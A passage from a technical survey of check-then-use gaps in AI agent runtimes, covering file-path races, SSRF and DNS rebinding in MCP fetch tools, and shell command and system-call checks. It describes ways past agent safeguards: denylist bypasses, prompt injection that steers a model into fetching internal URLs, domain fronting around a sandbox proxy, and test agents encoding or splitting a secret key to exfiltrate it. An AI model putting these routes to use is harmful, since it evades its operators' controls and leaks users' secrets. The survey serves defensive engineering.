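The last flag covers *bind mounts*, which make an existing directory appear at a second location. Containers often use them, and `RESOLVE_BENEATH` alone doesn't block paths that cross them. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks the special links under `/proc`, but this may change, so the Linux manual pages advise programs to set `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` as well.

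The developers could not simply add these flags to `openat`, because it ignores flags it doesn't recognise. LWN explains that on an older kernel, a program that requested a restricted open would get an unrestricted one and have no way to know. `openat2` returns an error for an unknown flag. On a kernel without `openat2`, the program can fall back to walking the path itself. The standard C library had no wrapper for `openat2` as of the manual's February 2026 edition, so C programs have to make the system call directly.

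`RESOLVE_BENEATH` limits where the lookup can go but does not guarantee that it reaches the authorised file. For example, it lets `reports/summary.txt` link to `.env` in the same project. That is fine if the agent may use everything in the workspace. If the rules protect some of its files, the tool still has to compare the opened file's inode with the one it authorised. `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` would reject this link, but it would not detect a renamed protected file.

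Other systems have a similar restriction. FreeBSD first offered a flag called `O_BENEATH`, but a bug made it ineffective. FreeBSD 13 replaced it with `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH`, which the Linux manual pages describe as functionally equivalent to the Linux flag. FreeBSD also has `AT_RESOLVE_BENEATH` for calls that use a path without opening the file, such as a permission check. Kelley (2026) added the option for Zig programs on FreeBSD and macOS in *std.Io.Dir*.

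### Removing access to ordinary paths

A flag protects only the call that uses it. A library in the same program that calls plain `open` can still reach anything the user can. Capsicum, a FreeBSD framework that Commey cites among designs that remove ambient authority, restricts the whole process. Once a process enters *capability mode*, it cannot open absolute paths and can reach files only through descriptors it already holds, including files below a directory descriptor. The process can also limit each descriptor to certain operations, such as reading. It cannot leave capability mode, and its child processes start in it.

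This makes a forgotten path check much less dangerous, but a developer has to adapt the program to open or receive everything it needs before it enters the mode. A library that loads its settings from `/etc` halfway through a task will fail.

WASI, a system interface for programs compiled to WebAssembly, starts from the same arrangement. The host opens certain directories in advance and passes them to the program, which can open files only relative to these *preopened directories*. An agent runtime could run a file tool this way and give it only the project directory. The host performs the lookups, so the program's confinement depends on the host, and Neil warns that not all WASI implementations fully support file system sandboxing.

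### Library support in Go, Rust and Windows

Most tool developers will use a library instead of these system calls. Go 1.24, released in 2025, introduced `os.Root`, a type that represents an open directory. When a program calls `root.Open("reports/summary.txt")`, the library rejects any path or link that leads outside the directory. It follows relative links that stay inside the directory, but rejects all absolute links. On Unix, it uses `openat`. On Windows, it opens a handle to the root directory, which prevents anyone from renaming or deleting the directory while the handle is open.

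According to Go's documentation (2024), `os.Root` doesn't stop a lookup from crossing into another mounted file system, using the special files under `/proc` or opening a device. Neil says that lookups can cross bind mounts because only an administrator can create them, and the library defends against what ordinary users can do. When Go code runs on Node.js, whose file interface has no `openat`, `os.Root` checks links by path and remains vulnerable to races. A developer who writes a tool once for several platforms could easily overlook this exception.

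Rust's cap-std library offers a similar type called `Dir` on Linux, macOS, FreeBSD and Windows. `Dir` refuses to create an absolute link, while `os.Root` will create a link to an outside location and only refuse to follow it. A second program that later opens that link by an ordinary path could then reach the outside location.

A `Dir` is close to a capability in Hardy's sense, because it identifies a directory and gives the holder access to it. cap-std's documentation describes its handles as unforgeable, except in code marked `unsafe`. This helps a careful programmer avoid mistakes but doesn't confine a hostile one. The library's early documentation states that it is not a sandbox for untrusted Rust code, which could call the ordinary file functions instead.

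The Windows counterpart to `openat` is `NtCreateFile`, which accepts a handle to a root directory and looks up the name from there, as Go's developers noted in the proposal for `os.Root`. Like plain `openat`, it only fixes the starting point, so a library has to add the rules about where links may lead.

The table compares what each option guarantees.

| Option | Guarantee | Where it works | Main limits |
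|---|---|---|---|
| Component walk with `O_NOFOLLOW` | Follows no link | Systems with `openat` | The tool must resolve legitimate links beforehand |
| `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | This lookup stays below a directory | Linux 5.6 and later | Rejects absolute links, allows mounts |
| `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Equivalent to the Linux flag | FreeBSD 13 and later | Applies to one call at a time |
| Capsicum capability mode | The whole process is limited to descriptors it holds | FreeBSD | Developers must adapt programs |
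| WASI preopened directories | The program is limited to directories the host supplies | WebAssembly hosts | Depends on the host's implementation |
| `os.Root` | Its operations stay below a directory | Go 1.24 and later | Rejects absolute links, allows mounts, open to races on Node.js |
| `Dir` in cap-std | Its operations stay below a directory | Rust on four systems | Rejects absolute links, other code can bypass it |
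| `NtCreateFile` with a root handle | The lookup starts from an open directory | Windows | A library must control links |

The extra system calls take time. On a system without `openat2`, cap-std opens `red/green/blue` with five calls, three to open the components and two to close the directories it no longer needs. With `openat2` it usually needs one. Neil says that `os.Root` can be much slower than ordinary file functions on paths with many components. The delay on a single read is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a model's answer, but it might matter for a tool that searches a large repository.

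### Three flaws in `os.Root`

In 2026, developers fixed three ways to escape `os.Root`. In two of them, the library held a descriptor but still used a name for part of the operation.

The first, CVE-2026-27139, affected directory listings. The program opened a directory safely, but the library then looked up each file's details by path. If someone swapped the directory for a link in between, the program received the size, permissions and modification time of a file outside the root. Go's developers noted that the flaw did not allow anyone to read or write files outside the root.

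NVD's *CVE 2026 32282* (2026) records the second, which was in the function that changes a file's permissions. The function checked that its target was not a link and then changed the permissions by name, with a flag that should have stopped the kernel from following a link. Neil explains in *internal/syscall/unix* that the Linux system call silently ignored that flag. This kind of failure led to `openat2`. The repaired version uses a newer system call that supports the flag or, on older kernels, opens the file first and changes its permissions through the descriptor.

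Exploiting the third flaw required no race. The library walked each path with `openat` and `O_NOFOLLOW`, as Commey's broker does, and relied on the kernel never following a link in the last component. But the kernel does follow that link if the name ends in a slash, so a path such as `reports/` could open a directory outside the root. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) lists this flaw as CVE-2026-39822, fixed in releases 1.25.12 and 1.26.5.

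The repaired library first removes trailing slashes and records separately that the path must lead to a directory. Go's developers also added tests that perform each operation with and without a root, across many arrangements of files and links, and compare the results. Anyone who writes a component walk by hand needs tests like these, because the code can look correct while relying on a wrong assumption about the kernel.

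### When the right file has the wrong contents

A descriptor fixes which file the tool uses, but not what the file contains. Suppose a tool opens `reports/summary.txt`, scans it for passwords, returns to the start of the file and uploads it. A background process could add a password between the scan and the upload. Comparing the device and inode numbers would not detect the change, because they would be the same at both points.

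One remedy is for the tool to read the file once, into memory or into a file that no one else can change, and then scan and upload that private copy. If another process writes to the original during the read, the copy may contain a mixture of old and new text, but the tool still scans exactly what it sends. Copying takes time and space in proportion to the file's size, and it leaves sensitive data in a second place. The copy also goes out of date, which matters if the tool has to merge an edit back into the original.

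A *content hash*, a short value computed from the file's bytes, needs less storage. With a secure hash function, finding different bytes that give the same value is impractical. The runtime records the hash at the check, computes it again at the use, and refuses the call if the two differ. It must then use the bytes it just hashed, because the file could change again before a second read. Hashing requires reading the whole file, and the hash can only detect a change, not restore the approved version.

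Commey's broker uses hashes to avoid unnecessary approvals. It records a SHA-256 hash of the last content an agent wrote to each path. If a rule would normally require approval to read the file, the agent can still read back its own text without approval as long as the file's content matches the hash. The broker keeps these hashes in memory, so the agent needs approval again after a restart.

Copying or hashing a file does not solve the problem of hard links. If `.env` is another name for the file, a private copy still contains the passwords. Commey's broker requires approval to read files with several names. It also refuses to start any program while the workspace contains such a file, because the program's sandbox applies its rules by path. This blocks work on some harmless projects, including repositories that git has cloned from a local directory using hard links, and the search for such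 files takes longer as the workspace grows.

### Tools that accept only a path

The runtime loses the binding between check and use when it opens and checks a file but then passes the file's path to another program. A code formatter that receives `reports/summary.txt` as an argument will look up the path again. Commey's system has this limit because it binds programs and their working directories by path.

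The runtime can often pass the open file instead of its path. If the program reads from standard input, the runtime connects the file's descriptor to that input, and the program needs no path. A child process can also inherit a descriptor, and on Linux it can refer to the open file through a path such as `/proc/self/fd/5`. But a program that opens its input with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` will reject such a path, because the flag currently blocks this kind of special link. A compiler that looks for other source files next to its input won't find them in `/proc`, and a formatter may need the file extension to recognise the language.

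Passing a descriptor also passes on access that is hard to withdraw. The kernel checks permissions when a program opens a file, so a child process that inherits a descriptor can generally keep using it after the user tightens the file's permissions. The runtime should open the file only for the operation the tool needs, and end the child process when its task is over.

For a tool that needs a whole directory of ordinary paths, the runtime can copy the project into a directory that only the runtime and the tool can change. The tool can then look up paths as usual, because no other process can redirect them. Copying a large repository takes more time and disk space, and the tool can still rearrange the files. The runtime also has to check the results again before it writes them back to the original project.

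## Checking URLs and network destinations

A tool that fetches web pages has the same problem with host names that a file tool has with paths. A rule may allow `docs.example.com`, but the tool connects to the IP address that name resolves to, and the name's owner can change the address at any time. The server can also redirect the tool to a different host.

### From a URL to a connection

Suppose an agent calls a fetch tool with `https://docs.example.com/guide`. The tool's HTTP library parses the URL into a scheme (`https`), a host name, a port (443 unless the URL gives another) and a path. It looks up the host name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns one or more IP addresses, and opens a connection to one of them. Because the scheme is `https`, the library encrypts the connection with TLS, and the server has to present a valid certificate for `docs.example.com`. The library then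 sends the request. If the response is a redirect, which contains a new URL, many libraries automatically repeat these steps with that URL.

The target of a network call is the IP address and port that the connection reaches. These can differ in several ways from the address and port the runtime checked.

| Step | How the destination can differ |
|---|---|
| Parse the URL | The check and the HTTP library use different parsers, which find different hosts in the same string |
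| Look up the host | The library repeats the lookup and gets another address |
| Connect | A proxy receives the host name and does its own lookup |
| Follow a redirect | The response names a host that the runtime never checked |

Include Security's *Mitigating SSRF in 2023* (2023) describes an example web application that looks up a host name, compares the address with a blocklist, and then passes the original URL to its HTTP library. Even with a perfect blocklist, the application would be vulnerable to redirects, repeated lookups and differences between parsers.

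### Internal services and cloud credentials

In a *server-side request forgery* (SSRF) attack, the attacker gets a server to send a request to a destination that the server can reach but the attacker cannot. The server is a confused deputy that misuses the authority its network position gives it. OWASP (2024), a software security organisation, notes that many servers run local services that often have no authentication.

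Cloud credentials are another common target. Cloud providers run a *metadata service* at 169.254.169.254, which can give temporary credentials to programs inside a virtual machine and can't be reached from outside it. agwa.name's *Preventing Server Side Request Forgery in Golang* cites the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, where an SSRF attack led to the theft of more than 100 million credit applications. Some metadata services now require a special header or token, so tools that can only fetch a plain URL can't get credentials from them.

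Many agent tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling external tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools. GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026) covers a flaw in auth-fetch-mcp, an MCP server that fetches pages requiring a login. The server did not validate URLs, so on a cloud machine its fetch tool could return the machine's credentials to the agent as if they were a web page. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found a tool for converting web pages to Markdown that checked only that the URL was not empty.

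The attacker doesn't need direct access to such a tool. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) explains that an attacker can steer the model into supplying a URL where the tool expects something else, such as an event identifier. The tool may then follow the URL from inside the server's network.

When an MCP client logs in to a server, it fetches URLs that the server supplies. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious server can point these URLs at internal addresses. A policy that inspects only tool calls will miss them, so the client's own HTTP code needs the same protection.

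### Addresses that a check misreads

Some SSRF checks fail even when nothing changes between check and use. The MCP server mcp-searxng compared the host name with a blocklist of private names and addresses but never resolved it. Anyone who owns a domain could therefore point it to a private address and pass the check. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53791* (2026) calls this a DNS rebinding bypass, but it works even if the address never changes. A file tool has the same flaw if it checks the text of a path without following symbolic links.

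Numeric addresses can also be written in more than one way. For example, an IPv6 address can contain an IPv4 address in either decimal or hexadecimal form. Version 3.0.1 of auth-fetch-mcp added a check for private addresses, but according to OSV's *CVE-2026-49857*, the URL parser rewrote the embedded address in hexadecimal and the check recognised only the decimal form. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49857* reports that version 3.0.2 decodes the hexadecimal form before testing it.

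A similar mismatch affected mcp-fetch through version 1.6.3. URLs enclose IPv6 addresses in square brackets, and the parser kept the brackets when it returned the host. VulnCheck's *mcp-fetch through 1.6.3 Server-Side Request Forgery via Unstripped IPv6 Literal Brackets* explains that the next function did not recognise the bracketed text as an address, so the code skipped its tests for private addresses. Removing the brackets first fixes this. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8fxj-2g9q-8fjw* (2025) records an earlier flaw that let attackers bypass the private-address check in fetch-mcp through version 1.0.2.

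The MCP guidance advises developers not to write their own address validation, because attackers use unusual encodings that custom parsers often miss. It is safer to convert the address to its numeric value with a well-tested library, convert any embedded IPv4 address as well, and apply the rules to the result.

### DNS rebinding

In *DNS rebinding*, the owner of a domain changes its IP address between two lookups. Suppose an agent requests `http://news.example/story`, and the runtime blocks private addresses. Here, 203.0.113.10 stands for any public address.

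| Time | Event | Where `news.example` leads |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | The runtime looks up the name and allows the fetch | 203.0.113.10, a public web server |
| t2 | The domain's owner changes the DNS answer | 10.0.0.5, a private address |
| t3 | The HTTP library looks up the name again and connects | 10.0.0.5, an internal administration server |

At t3, the library sends a request for `/story` to the internal server. If that server answers requests for any host name, the agent receives the response.

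An attacker who owns a domain controls the name server that answers for it, so they don't need to run code on the user's machine. They can give each DNS answer a very short lifetime, which is how long a computer may reuse it before asking again. Some systems keep answers for longer, so an attempt can fail, but the attacker can usually try again with a new name.

An `https` URL would give some protection because the internal server would have to present a certificate for `news.example`. It normally doesn't have one, so the library would end the connection before sending the request. The protection is lost if the tool ignores certificate errors or follows a redirect to a plain `http` URL.

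The MCP server mcp-atlassian, which connects agents to the workplace tools Jira and Confluence, let callers name the host in a request header. A fix for an earlier SSRF vulnerability looked up the host and checked that its addresses were public, but then discarded them and built the request from the host name, which could resolve to a different address by then. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-489g-7rxv-6c8q* (2026) recommends connecting to the address that passed the check, and lists 0.22.0 as the first fixed version.

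The advisory's test ran the real checking function with two simulated lookups. The first returned a public address, which passed the check, and the second returned the metadata service's address. The test shows that the code did not bind the connection to the checked address, but it was not an attack on a running server. A real attacker would also need a name server that changed its answer at the right moment.

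The term "DNS rebinding" also covers an attack in the opposite direction, where a malicious web page uses the visitor's browser to reach an MCP server on the visitor's machine. The PyPA Advisory Database's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026) reports that MCP's Python library did not enable protection against this by default for servers that use HTTP. Checking the addresses that an agent's fetch tool connects to would not help, because the browser makes the request.

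### Redirects, proxies and browsers

A redirect can change the destination without a race. A permitted server can redirect the request to an internal address, and the HTTP library will follow it. The tool can refuse all redirects, but many ordinary sites use them. Otherwise, it has to turn off automatic redirects and check each new URL as carefully as the original. Commey's broker follows a redirect only if the agent could have requested the new URL without approval.

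Many company networks require programs to send web traffic through a *proxy*, a server that makes connections on their behalf. The tool usually gives the proxy a host name, and the proxy looks it up again, possibly in a network with different internal services. The request then goes to the address the proxy finds, regardless of which address the tool checked.

The open-source agent OpenClaw had three flaws of this kind in a few months. VulDB's *Submit #795224* describes a gap between the host check and the request in its fetch tool, in versions up to 2026.1.26. By March, the tool normally connected to the address it had checked, but if the user's environment specified a proxy, OpenClaw could send the request through the proxy without that protection. The fix, in version 2026.3.2 according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375* (2026), still connects to the checked address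 for untrusted URLs and allows the proxy route only for endpoints the operator explicitly trusts.

OpenClaw's browser tool looked up a host name and checked the resulting address, but the Chromium browser could then use a different one. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-XQ94-R468-QWGJ* (2026), version 2026.4.10 fixed this by refusing host names that are not on the allowlist when a restrictive policy is in force. With this fix, OpenClaw does not need to control Chromium's lookups, but the agent can no longer open unfamiliar sites under that policy.

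Browsers also load images and scripts from other hosts, and scripts can open new pages. For auth-fetch-mcp, SecureLayer7 reports a recommendation to repeat the URL check at every page navigation. The repeated check catches redirects but does not alone stop DNS rebinding, because the browser still looks up the hostname after the check.

A browser tool can expose more than a tool that only fetches URLs, because it may use the person's own browser profile. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, cites a public report of server-side request forgery (SSRF) in a browser-automation server from Microsoft's playwright-mcp project. The reported impact included access to sites where the person was logged in.

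### Connecting to the tested address

A tool can close these gaps by looking up each name once and connecting to an address from that lookup. The following version of a fetch also handles redirects:

```
repeat for at most 5 URLs:
    target = parse(url)
    refuse unless target's scheme, host and port are allowed
    addresses = look_up(target.host)
    refuse if any address is not public
    connection = connect(addresses[0], target.port)
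    start TLS, requiring a certificate for target.host
    response = send the request for target
    return response unless it is a redirect
    url = the URL in the redirect
refuse
```

The tool parses each URL once and uses the result for both the check and the request, so two parsers can't produce different results. It checks the host against any allowlist before the DNS lookup, because the lookup can reveal data. An agent could put a stolen password in a host name, and the owner of that domain would receive it in the DNS query even if the tool refused to connect.

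Testing every address matters because a library may try the next one if the first doesn't answer. *CWE-918*, a guide to fixing SSRF, recommends refusing the request if any address is private, although ignoring private addresses and connecting only to a tested public one would also be safe.

The tool connects by address but must keep the original host name for the rest of the exchange. UnveilTech's *SSRF defense in depth* makes the same point. One machine often serves many sites and uses the name to choose which certificate and page to send. If a developer replaces the host name in the URL with the address, the certificate check will usually fail. Turning off the check would remove the error, but the tool could no longer verify that it had reached the right site.

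Like an open file descriptor, an open connection stays with its original target even if the DNS record changes. A tool can also let its HTTP library look up the hostname, as long as the tool checks the chosen address just before connecting. Syed's draft requires a check at connection time, but it is one person's proposal and not an agreed standard.

FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, includes a fetch function that works in much the same way. According to FastMCP's *ssrf*, the function accepts only HTTPS, tests the addresses, connects directly to one that passed, and doesn't follow redirects. It allows only globally reachable addresses, which excludes special ranges that a short blocklist might omit. The function is for small documents used in authentication and has a default limit of 5 KB, so a general web tool would need a higher limit and support for redirects.

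This approach also blocks legitimate private destinations, such as a company's internal documentation or a test server on the developer's machine. OpenAI's coding agent Codex blocks private destinations by default but lets users add an exception for a specific local address.

Commey's broker implements part of the bound version. It parses the URL once, sends the request to that parsed URL, ignores any system proxy, and ties each permission to a host and port. The full system let two of nine network attacks succeed and held another for approval, while a tool allowlist alone let eight succeed.

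When Commey removed the strict outbound rules, three more attacks succeeded. One reached a different port on a permitted host, and another followed a redirect to an internal service. The third used an automatic permission for one service to reach an endpoint on the same host that should have required approval. All three involve ports or redirects, so the result doesn't show how well the broker resists DNS rebinding. Commey acknowledges that the broker matches endpoints by host name and would therefore connect to an internal address if a permitted name resolved to one. To exploit this, an attacker would need to control the DNS record of a host on the allowlist, which is much harder when the allowlist contains a few trusted hosts than when it allows any public site.

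### Enforcing the rule outside the tool

A fetch tool's checks don't apply to other programs. An agent with a shell can run `curl`, or write a script that opens its own connection. To cover these, the runtime has to isolate the agent's programs so that they can reach the network only through a proxy or firewall.

Anthropic does this for shell commands in Claude Code by giving the sandbox a single channel to a proxy outside it. Docker blocks direct connections from its agent sandboxes and sends permitted web traffic through a proxy. But the boundary may not cover every tool. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and the processes they start, while separate permission rules cover its web-fetching tool.

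A proxy is a good place to bind addresses because one program can look up the name, check the result and connect. The MCP guidance recommends proxies such as Smokescreen for this reason. But a proxy that only compares host names with an allowlist has the same weakness as Commey's broker. OpenAI's proxy for Codex also looks up the address and blocks names that resolve to private addresses, even if they are on the allowlist. OpenAI calls this check "best-effort", however.

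Encryption limits what a proxy can check. For an HTTPS request, the program sends the proxy the host and port, then exchanges encrypted data with the site. Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks connections by host name and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish reading a public page from uploading a file to the same site.

The host name that a proxy checks may also differ from the site that receives the request. In *domain fronting*, which Anthropic lists as a possible way around its filter, a program gives the proxy the name of a permitted site but names a different one inside the encrypted request. If the same provider hosts both sites, it may deliver the request to the second one. A proxy can compare the two names if it decrypts the traffic, but then every program behind it must trust its certificate, and anyone who compromises the proxy can read the passwords and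 other data that pass through it.

A firewall is a simpler way to check addresses. On Linux, a *network namespace* gives a group of processes their own network connections and firewall rules. The kernel checks each packet's destination when sending it, so a second DNS lookup can't get around the rules. *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* describes a setup that lets Claude Code reach the public internet but blocks internal addresses. If the traffic goes through a proxy, however, the firewall can check only the proxy's address, so the proxy needs its own rules.

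| Where the rule applies | What it can check in an HTTPS request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the fetch tool | Full URL, headers and content | Other programs can bypass it |
| Proxy without decryption | Host name and port, and the address if it looks up the name | Can't check the page or the content |
| Proxy with decryption | Full URL, headers and content | Has access to passwords and private data |
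| Firewall in a network namespace | Address and port | Can't distinguish sites that share an address |

These methods work best together. A firewall can block internal addresses for every program, while the proxy restricts host names and the fetch tool applies rules to full URLs. Little research has examined how well such combinations work for agents. Rashidi's survey places only one paper in the category for controlling outbound network traffic.

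### What a fixed address leaves open

A tool can connect to the tested address and still reach the wrong site, because a hosting company may serve many unrelated customers from one address. The host name and its certificate therefore still need checking. Permission for the right host name may also be too broad. Docker warns that permission to use `github.com` covers everything on the site, including material that strangers have uploaded.

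The content can also change while the address stays the same. A server can return a harmless page when the runtime checks the address and different text when the agent fetches it a moment later. As with files, the runtime can prevent this by giving the agent the same copy it checked.

Address binding can't control what an agent sends to a permitted destination either. In both network attacks that succeeded against Commey's full system, the agent sent a secret access key to an allowed endpoint. It encoded the key in one attack and split it across two requests in the other, so the broker's search for known key formats missed it. Commey suggests tracking sensitive data from the moment the agent reads it, or never giving one agent access to both sensitive data and an outside destination.

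## Checking commands and the programs they start

An agent that can run shell commands can read files and open connections without the file or fetch tools, so runtimes usually check commands too. Many compare the command line with a list of permitted or forbidden commands. A command line identifies what will happen less reliably than a path or URL identifies its target, because the result depends on several programs and files, some of which can change after the check.

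### How a command gets its behaviour

Suppose an agent runs `make report` to rebuild its summary of test results. `make` is a build tool that reads its instructions from a project file called a makefile. The table shows what determines the command's effect.

| Stage | What it decides | What can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Which programs to start, with which arguments | Variables, and the files that match a wildcard |
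| Search path, the list of directories that hold programs | Which file on disk is `make` | A program of the same name in an earlier directory |
| Option parser | What each argument means | A different version of the program |
| Configuration files | Default settings, and other programs to run | An edit to the project or the user's settings |
| Script | The actions to perform | An edit to the script or to a library it loads |

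The text of the command `make report` gives almost no information about what it will do. The agent can edit the makefile in one tool call and run `make report` in the next, and a rule that allows the command will still allow it after the edit.

A git command that looks read-only can still start other programs. Commey notes that a repository can contain settings that cause git to run them. Git recognises a repository by the files inside a directory, whatever the directory's name, so a planted folder can supply these settings to a routine git command.

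The agent runtime may load project files in the same way. Rashidi cites CVE-2025-59536, a flaw in versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111. If a user started the program in an untrusted project, it could run the project's code before the user answered the dialog asking whether to trust the project.

### Lists of permitted and forbidden commands

A denylist blocks commands that its author considers dangerous. Different command lines can delete the same file, and the list has to cover all of them to prevent the deletion. It can therefore fail even if nothing changes between the check and the run.

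According to Rashidi, ShellSieve's researchers used a language model to propose ways past 1,709 denylists collected from GitHub, then tested the proposals in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists could be bypassed, depending on the class of bypass. ShellSieve's own paper divides the results by seven kinds of file operation and, for each kind, counts only the lists that try to block it. The percentages measure how many lists can be bypassed, not how often an agent would bypass one during ordinary work.

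An allowlist is safer than a denylist because it rejects commands its author didn't think of. But a permitted program may have options that write files or start other programs, so the runtime has to check the arguments as well.

Commey's broker does this for git. It accepts a program name and a list of arguments, and maps the name to a program file that it chose at start-up, so a later change to the search path has no effect. The first argument must be an approved git subcommand. Subcommands that only read the repository or stage changes run automatically, while those that alter history or working files need a person's approval. The broker refuses options that write files, run programs or select another repository. Git accepts shortened option names, so the broker also refuses any abbreviation that could stand for one of these options.

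All these rules cover only git, and someone has to review them whenever a new version adds an option. The approach doesn't work for interpreters such as Python. Commey points out that an interpreter accepts any program as an argument, so no check on its arguments can make it safe. Build tools and test runners pose a similar problem, since their purpose is to execute code from the project.

### Inspecting a script before running it

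The agent or its runtime can read the script as well as the command that starts it. The check then covers the code itself, but only if the code that runs is the same code that was read.

A background process can edit a script in the workspace after the inspection. If the script comes from the web, a command that downloads and runs it contacts the server again, and the server can return a different script. *Bypassing Cursor Agents Guardrails through a Script Inspection Design Flaw* (Lavi, 2026), published by the security company Arnica, reports that Cursor's coding agent inspected an installation script and then ran a newly downloaded one, which could differ from the one it had inspected. Cursor classified the finding as "out of scope".

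The runtime can close this gap by downloading the script once and using the same copy for both steps:

```
text   = fetch(url)                      # the only download
copy   = save(text, private_directory)   # the agent can't write here
digest = sha256(copy)

refuse unless inspect(copy)
refuse unless sha256(copy) == digest
run("/usr/bin/bash", copy)
```

Most of the protection comes from keeping the script's copy in a private directory. A shell typically reads a script piece by piece as it executes it, so editing a copy in the workspace during the run could change commands that haven't started yet. The copy therefore has to stay unchanged until the script ends.

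The hash catches mistakes in the directory's permissions and gives the log an exact record of what ran. The runtime can also compare it with a checksum from the script's publisher. The comparison adds little if the checksum comes from the same server as the script, because anyone who can replace one can usually replace the other.

The script may also download more code, load a library or call `make`. The runtime has to fetch, inspect and store each of these in the same way, or treat its effects as unknown. Some scripts are hard to judge by reading because they behave differently depending on the date or the machine. If a language model inspects the script, instructions in the comments can mislead it.

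### Reading a system call's arguments

A runtime can instead monitor a program's *system calls*, which are its requests to the kernel. Any program has to make one to open a file, connect to a server or start another program, whatever its command line looked like. A monitor can pause each call, read its arguments, and allow or block it.

The gap between check and use reappears here because of how programs pass arguments to the kernel. A program passes a number directly, and the kernel copies it at once. For a longer value, such as a path or a network address, the program passes a *pointer* to the value in its own memory. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, explains that the kernel copies such a value only just before using it, so the program can change it after the monitor has checked it.

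| Time | Event | Path in the program's memory |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | The program asks to open a file | `reports/summary.txt` |
| t2 | The monitor reads the path and allows the call | `reports/summary.txt` |
| t3 | Another thread of the program overwrites the path | `/home/ana/private.txt` |
| t4 | The kernel copies the path and opens the file | `/home/ana/private.txt` |

In this *argument race*, the name itself changes, not just the object it leads to as in the earlier file races, so resolving the path more carefully at t2 would not help. The attack requires memory that more than one thread or process can write to, which any program with several threads has.

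Garfinkel encountered races between check and use while building Janus, a sandbox in which a kernel module paused system calls and a separate process applied the policy. Threads can share a working directory, so one thread could request a relative path and another could change the directory after Janus approved the request.

Janus had a related problem with keeping its own record of the kernel's state. An early version recorded the type of each network socket when the program created it. But it did not handle a call that makes an existing socket number refer to a different socket, so a program could use a socket type that the policy prohibited. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code and others had reviewed it, yet nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later. The fix was to ask the kernel for the socket's current type.

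Watson's 2007 paper, *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, showed that argument races were practical against the security systems GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG. GSWTK came with 23 monitors for Unix systems, and 16 of them had at least one vulnerability. Watson confirmed the attack on some of these and found the rest by reading the code. One of the unaffected monitors used only the number identifying each system call, and another relied on the process's credentials, which the kernel holds.

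On Watson's 3.2 GHz test machine, the gap between check and use in GSWTK was often 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or about two to five microseconds. In Systrace, which consulted a separate process, it was over 100,000 cycles. The attacks succeeded every time on both systems, so the shorter gap gave no measurable protection.

The same kind of race can falsify a log. A pre-release version of `sudo`, a program for running commands with another user's rights, used Systrace to log the commands people ran. Watson made it log different commands from those the kernel executed. An agent runtime that logs commands this way could also record the wrong ones, even if it never blocks a command.

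Linux's built-in system-call filter, *seccomp*, avoids argument races by not following pointers. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (2023) attributes this to the risk that the data a pointer refers to could change between check and use. As a result, a seccomp filter can block every attempt to open a file, but it can't allow some paths and block others.

A newer feature, seccomp user notification, pauses a call and sends it to a supervisor process, which can read the program's memory. The race returns if the supervisor reads a path and then tells the kernel to continue the call. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) cites the Linux manual page's warning that the kernel reads the values that the call's arguments point to again after the supervisor answers.

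### Removing the second read

Janus solved the problem by copying each sensitive argument into kernel memory before checking it and making the kernel use that copy. This took about a quarter of the code in its kernel module, which had fewer than 2,000 lines. Garfinkel thought it was easy to verify that programs couldn't alter the copies, but worried that an error in the module might let a program read kernel memory.

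Another option is to make the program's memory read-only during the call. This can break legitimate programs, because other threads may need to write to data stored next to the arguments. It is also hard to implement correctly, and Watson found several flaws in CerbNG's version.

In Ostia, a 2004 sandbox by Garfinkel and colleagues, the confined program couldn't open files itself. It sent a request to a trusted process, which checked the path, opened the file and passed back a descriptor. The program couldn't change the path after the check because the trusted process used its own copy. The trusted process still had to open the file safely, because the same path could lead to a different file after the check.

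The kernel can also apply the rules itself. The launcher gives it the rules before the program starts, and the kernel checks them as part of each access, using the path it has already copied. Linux offers this through *Landlock* and macOS through *Seatbelt*. Landlock needs no administrator rights, which suits an agent on a developer's own machine. Commey's broker translates its file rules into a Seatbelt profile so that they also apply to the programs it starts. The broker writes the rules in reverse order because it follows the first rule that matches, while Seatbelt follows the last.

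Landlock's rules can limit which directories a program reads and writes and which TCP ports it uses, but they don't cover UDP and can't restrict connections by host name. Sandlock, a sandbox for agents on Linux, therefore adds a supervisor for decisions that depend on values known only while the program is running.

When a confined program tries to connect to a server, Sandlock's supervisor copies the address into its own memory and checks that copy. It then duplicates the program's socket and makes the connection itself. It never lets the kernel continue the original call, so the kernel doesn't read the program's version of the address.

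Starting a new program is harder to delegate because the new program has to replace the one that made the call. Sandlock instead freezes every thread and process that could change the call's arguments, reads the arguments, and lets the call continue. If it can't freeze all of those threads and processes, it refuses the call. It doesn't use this method for file paths, which it leaves to Landlock.

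Wang and Zheng report that Sandlock behaved correctly in all ten of their tests. The tests covered ordinary access to files and servers, separation between stages of a task, and limits on processes and memory. None of them included an argument race, so the claim that Sandlock prevents such races depends on the reasoning behind its design.

Sandlock adds little delay to most agent tasks. It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, while Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. Passing each network message through the supervisor increased a local round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and will not run on older kernels, where it would have to enforce a weaker policy.

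### Checking the command or confining the process

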